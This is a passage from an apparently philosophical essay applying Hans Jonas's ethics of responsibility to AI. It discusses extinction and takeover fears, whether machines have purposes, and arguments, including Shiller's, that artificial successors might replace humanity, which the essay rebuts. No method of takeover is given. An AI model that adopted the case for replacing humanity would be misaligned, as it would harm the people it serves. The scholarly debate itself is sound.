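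This danger doesn't depend on a sudden takeover. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are exaggerated. According to TVW, he thinks the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will filter all the information people receive. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to the power of the companies that own the technology. A follower of Jonas can share these critics' concern about who controls AI without accepting their doubts about extinction.

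Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, take from Jonas the principle that humanity must exist and make survival the first of five values for AI systems, followed by existence across generations, society, education and truth. They argue that valuing extinction is absurd because it means valuing an end to all valuing. Like Tiarsmith's argument, this fails the promising test, because a person can value something without valuing that there be someone to value it. Their list also leaves out the part of Jonas's imperative that matters most here. Machines could keep people alive, well educated and truthfully informed for generations, and still make every important decision for them.

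Others add little to Jonas's general warnings. Kuzmenko, Khalipova and Lesnikova (2026), in *AI and Human Responsibility*, draw on twentieth-century humanists and trace the threat from AI to a neglect of people's "spiritual rationality". They think distinguishing this from the rationality of machines will make the "red lines" for AI more concrete, but a regulator couldn't use spiritual rationality to decide whether to license a system. The conference paper that rereads Jonas in light of AI is more useful because it at least compares his reasons for preventing extinction with those of other philosophers.

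### Whether machines can have purposes

Jonas had considered whether machines have purposes long before he wrote about responsibility. "Cybernetics and Purpose", a chapter of *The Phenomenon of Life*, goes back to an article he published in 1953. In it he criticised *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1943 three of its founders, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, had described some machines as purposeful in themselves. One of their examples was a torpedo that detects a ship, measures how far its course is off, and corrects the error until it hits. They called this kind of correction *negative feedback*.

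Jonas replied that the torpedo serves a purpose but doesn't have one, much as he would later say of the clock. The navy wants to sink the ship, and the feedback merely connects a sensor to a rudder. In an animal, desire comes between perceiving and moving. A hungry dog that smells meat runs towards it because it wants to eat, and it wants to eat because it will die without food. A torpedo can lie in a warehouse for ten years and still be a torpedo, whereas a dog has to keep its metabolism going to exist. Jonas concluded that only a being with needs of its own can have purposes of its own.

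By Jonas's standard, today's AI systems have no purposes of their own, because they don't have to act to stay in existence. A company can store a model on a disk, leave it for a year and start it again unchanged. Such systems can still be dangerous, just as a torpedo can sink a ship without wanting to. Henriques notes that Yudkowsky's warning about human extinction doesn't require a conscious machine, only one that can do what intelligent beings do. Bareis and colleagues are right to criticise papers that take machine consciousness for granted, but their criticism doesn't apply to his warning.

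Jonas's conclusion is also less secure than his example suggests. A mathematician may care about a proof that does nothing to keep her alive, and a hunger striker puts a cause ahead of food. Jonas could reply that humans can care about such things only because they descend from creatures that had to eat. That may explain how caring arose on earth, but it doesn't show that caring could never arise another way. His argument also seems to allow that an artificial organism could care about things if it had to find energy and rebuild its body from new matter, since it would then have needs of its own.

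### Artificial successors

Bareis and colleagues quote a paper by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who suggest preparing "heirs" in case humanity dies out. The heirs would be "humanoid robots that reproduce our salient characteristics by imitation". If Jonas was right about machines, these robots would not continue human responsibility, even if they imitated it.

If the successors instead had purposes of their own, could understand that someone needed help, and could choose to give or refuse it, responsibility would outlast the last human beings. Jonas's late argument would then lose its force, just as it would if astronomers found responsible beings on another planet. If everyone decided to stop having children, the argument would give them no reason to change their minds.

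The wording of the imperative gives a different answer, since it calls for "genuine human life" and the continuation of humanity on earth. One could take "human" to mean any free and responsible being, and some of Jonas's writing supports this, such as his remark that people must secure candidates for a moral order. But he also valued birth, death and the arrival of people who see the world for the first time. A population of machines that copied themselves and never died would lack all of this. Jonas did not decide this case, and the wording can't settle it without a reason why the candidates must be human.

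The argument in Jonas's 1979 book might even favour replacing people with machines. If artificial beings had more freedom than people and could look after the planet better, his ranking of living things would put them ahead of humanity. A defender of Jonas could say that the duty only requires some responsible beings to exist, not the best possible ones. That would remove the reason for replacing people, but the defender would still need a reason for keeping them.

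The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017) that if people can create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, they should bring about their own extinction and leave the planet's limited resources to those beings. He thinks people may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits they choose. He argues that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if this requires only a fairly small sacrifice, and that humans would compete with the artificial beings for resources. Nobody would have to be killed, since people could stop having children.

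Shiller's case depends on the idea that people have a reason to create beings who would have better lives. If Narveson was right to reject that idea, nobody owes a better life to artificial beings who don't yet exist. Jonas would add that happiness is the wrong measure.

The wager rule gives a more practical reply. A machine might talk convincingly about its duties and feelings and still be like the torpedo. If people died out for the sake of such machines, they would leave a world in which nobody was responsible for anything or even enjoyed being alive. If the chance of that mistake were one in a hundred, people would be staking humanity's existence on an improvement, at a risk more than 3,000 times Compton's limit. They also could not correct the mistake once the last human had died.

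This reply would fail if people could be certain that the successors were free, responsible and happy. A defender of humanity would then need something like Johann Frick's view that humanity is worth keeping for its own sake, even if something better could replace it. Jonas's argument from responsibility doesn't show that humanity has this kind of value. But it doesn't support Shiller's conclusion either, because people could create responsible machines and keep having children.
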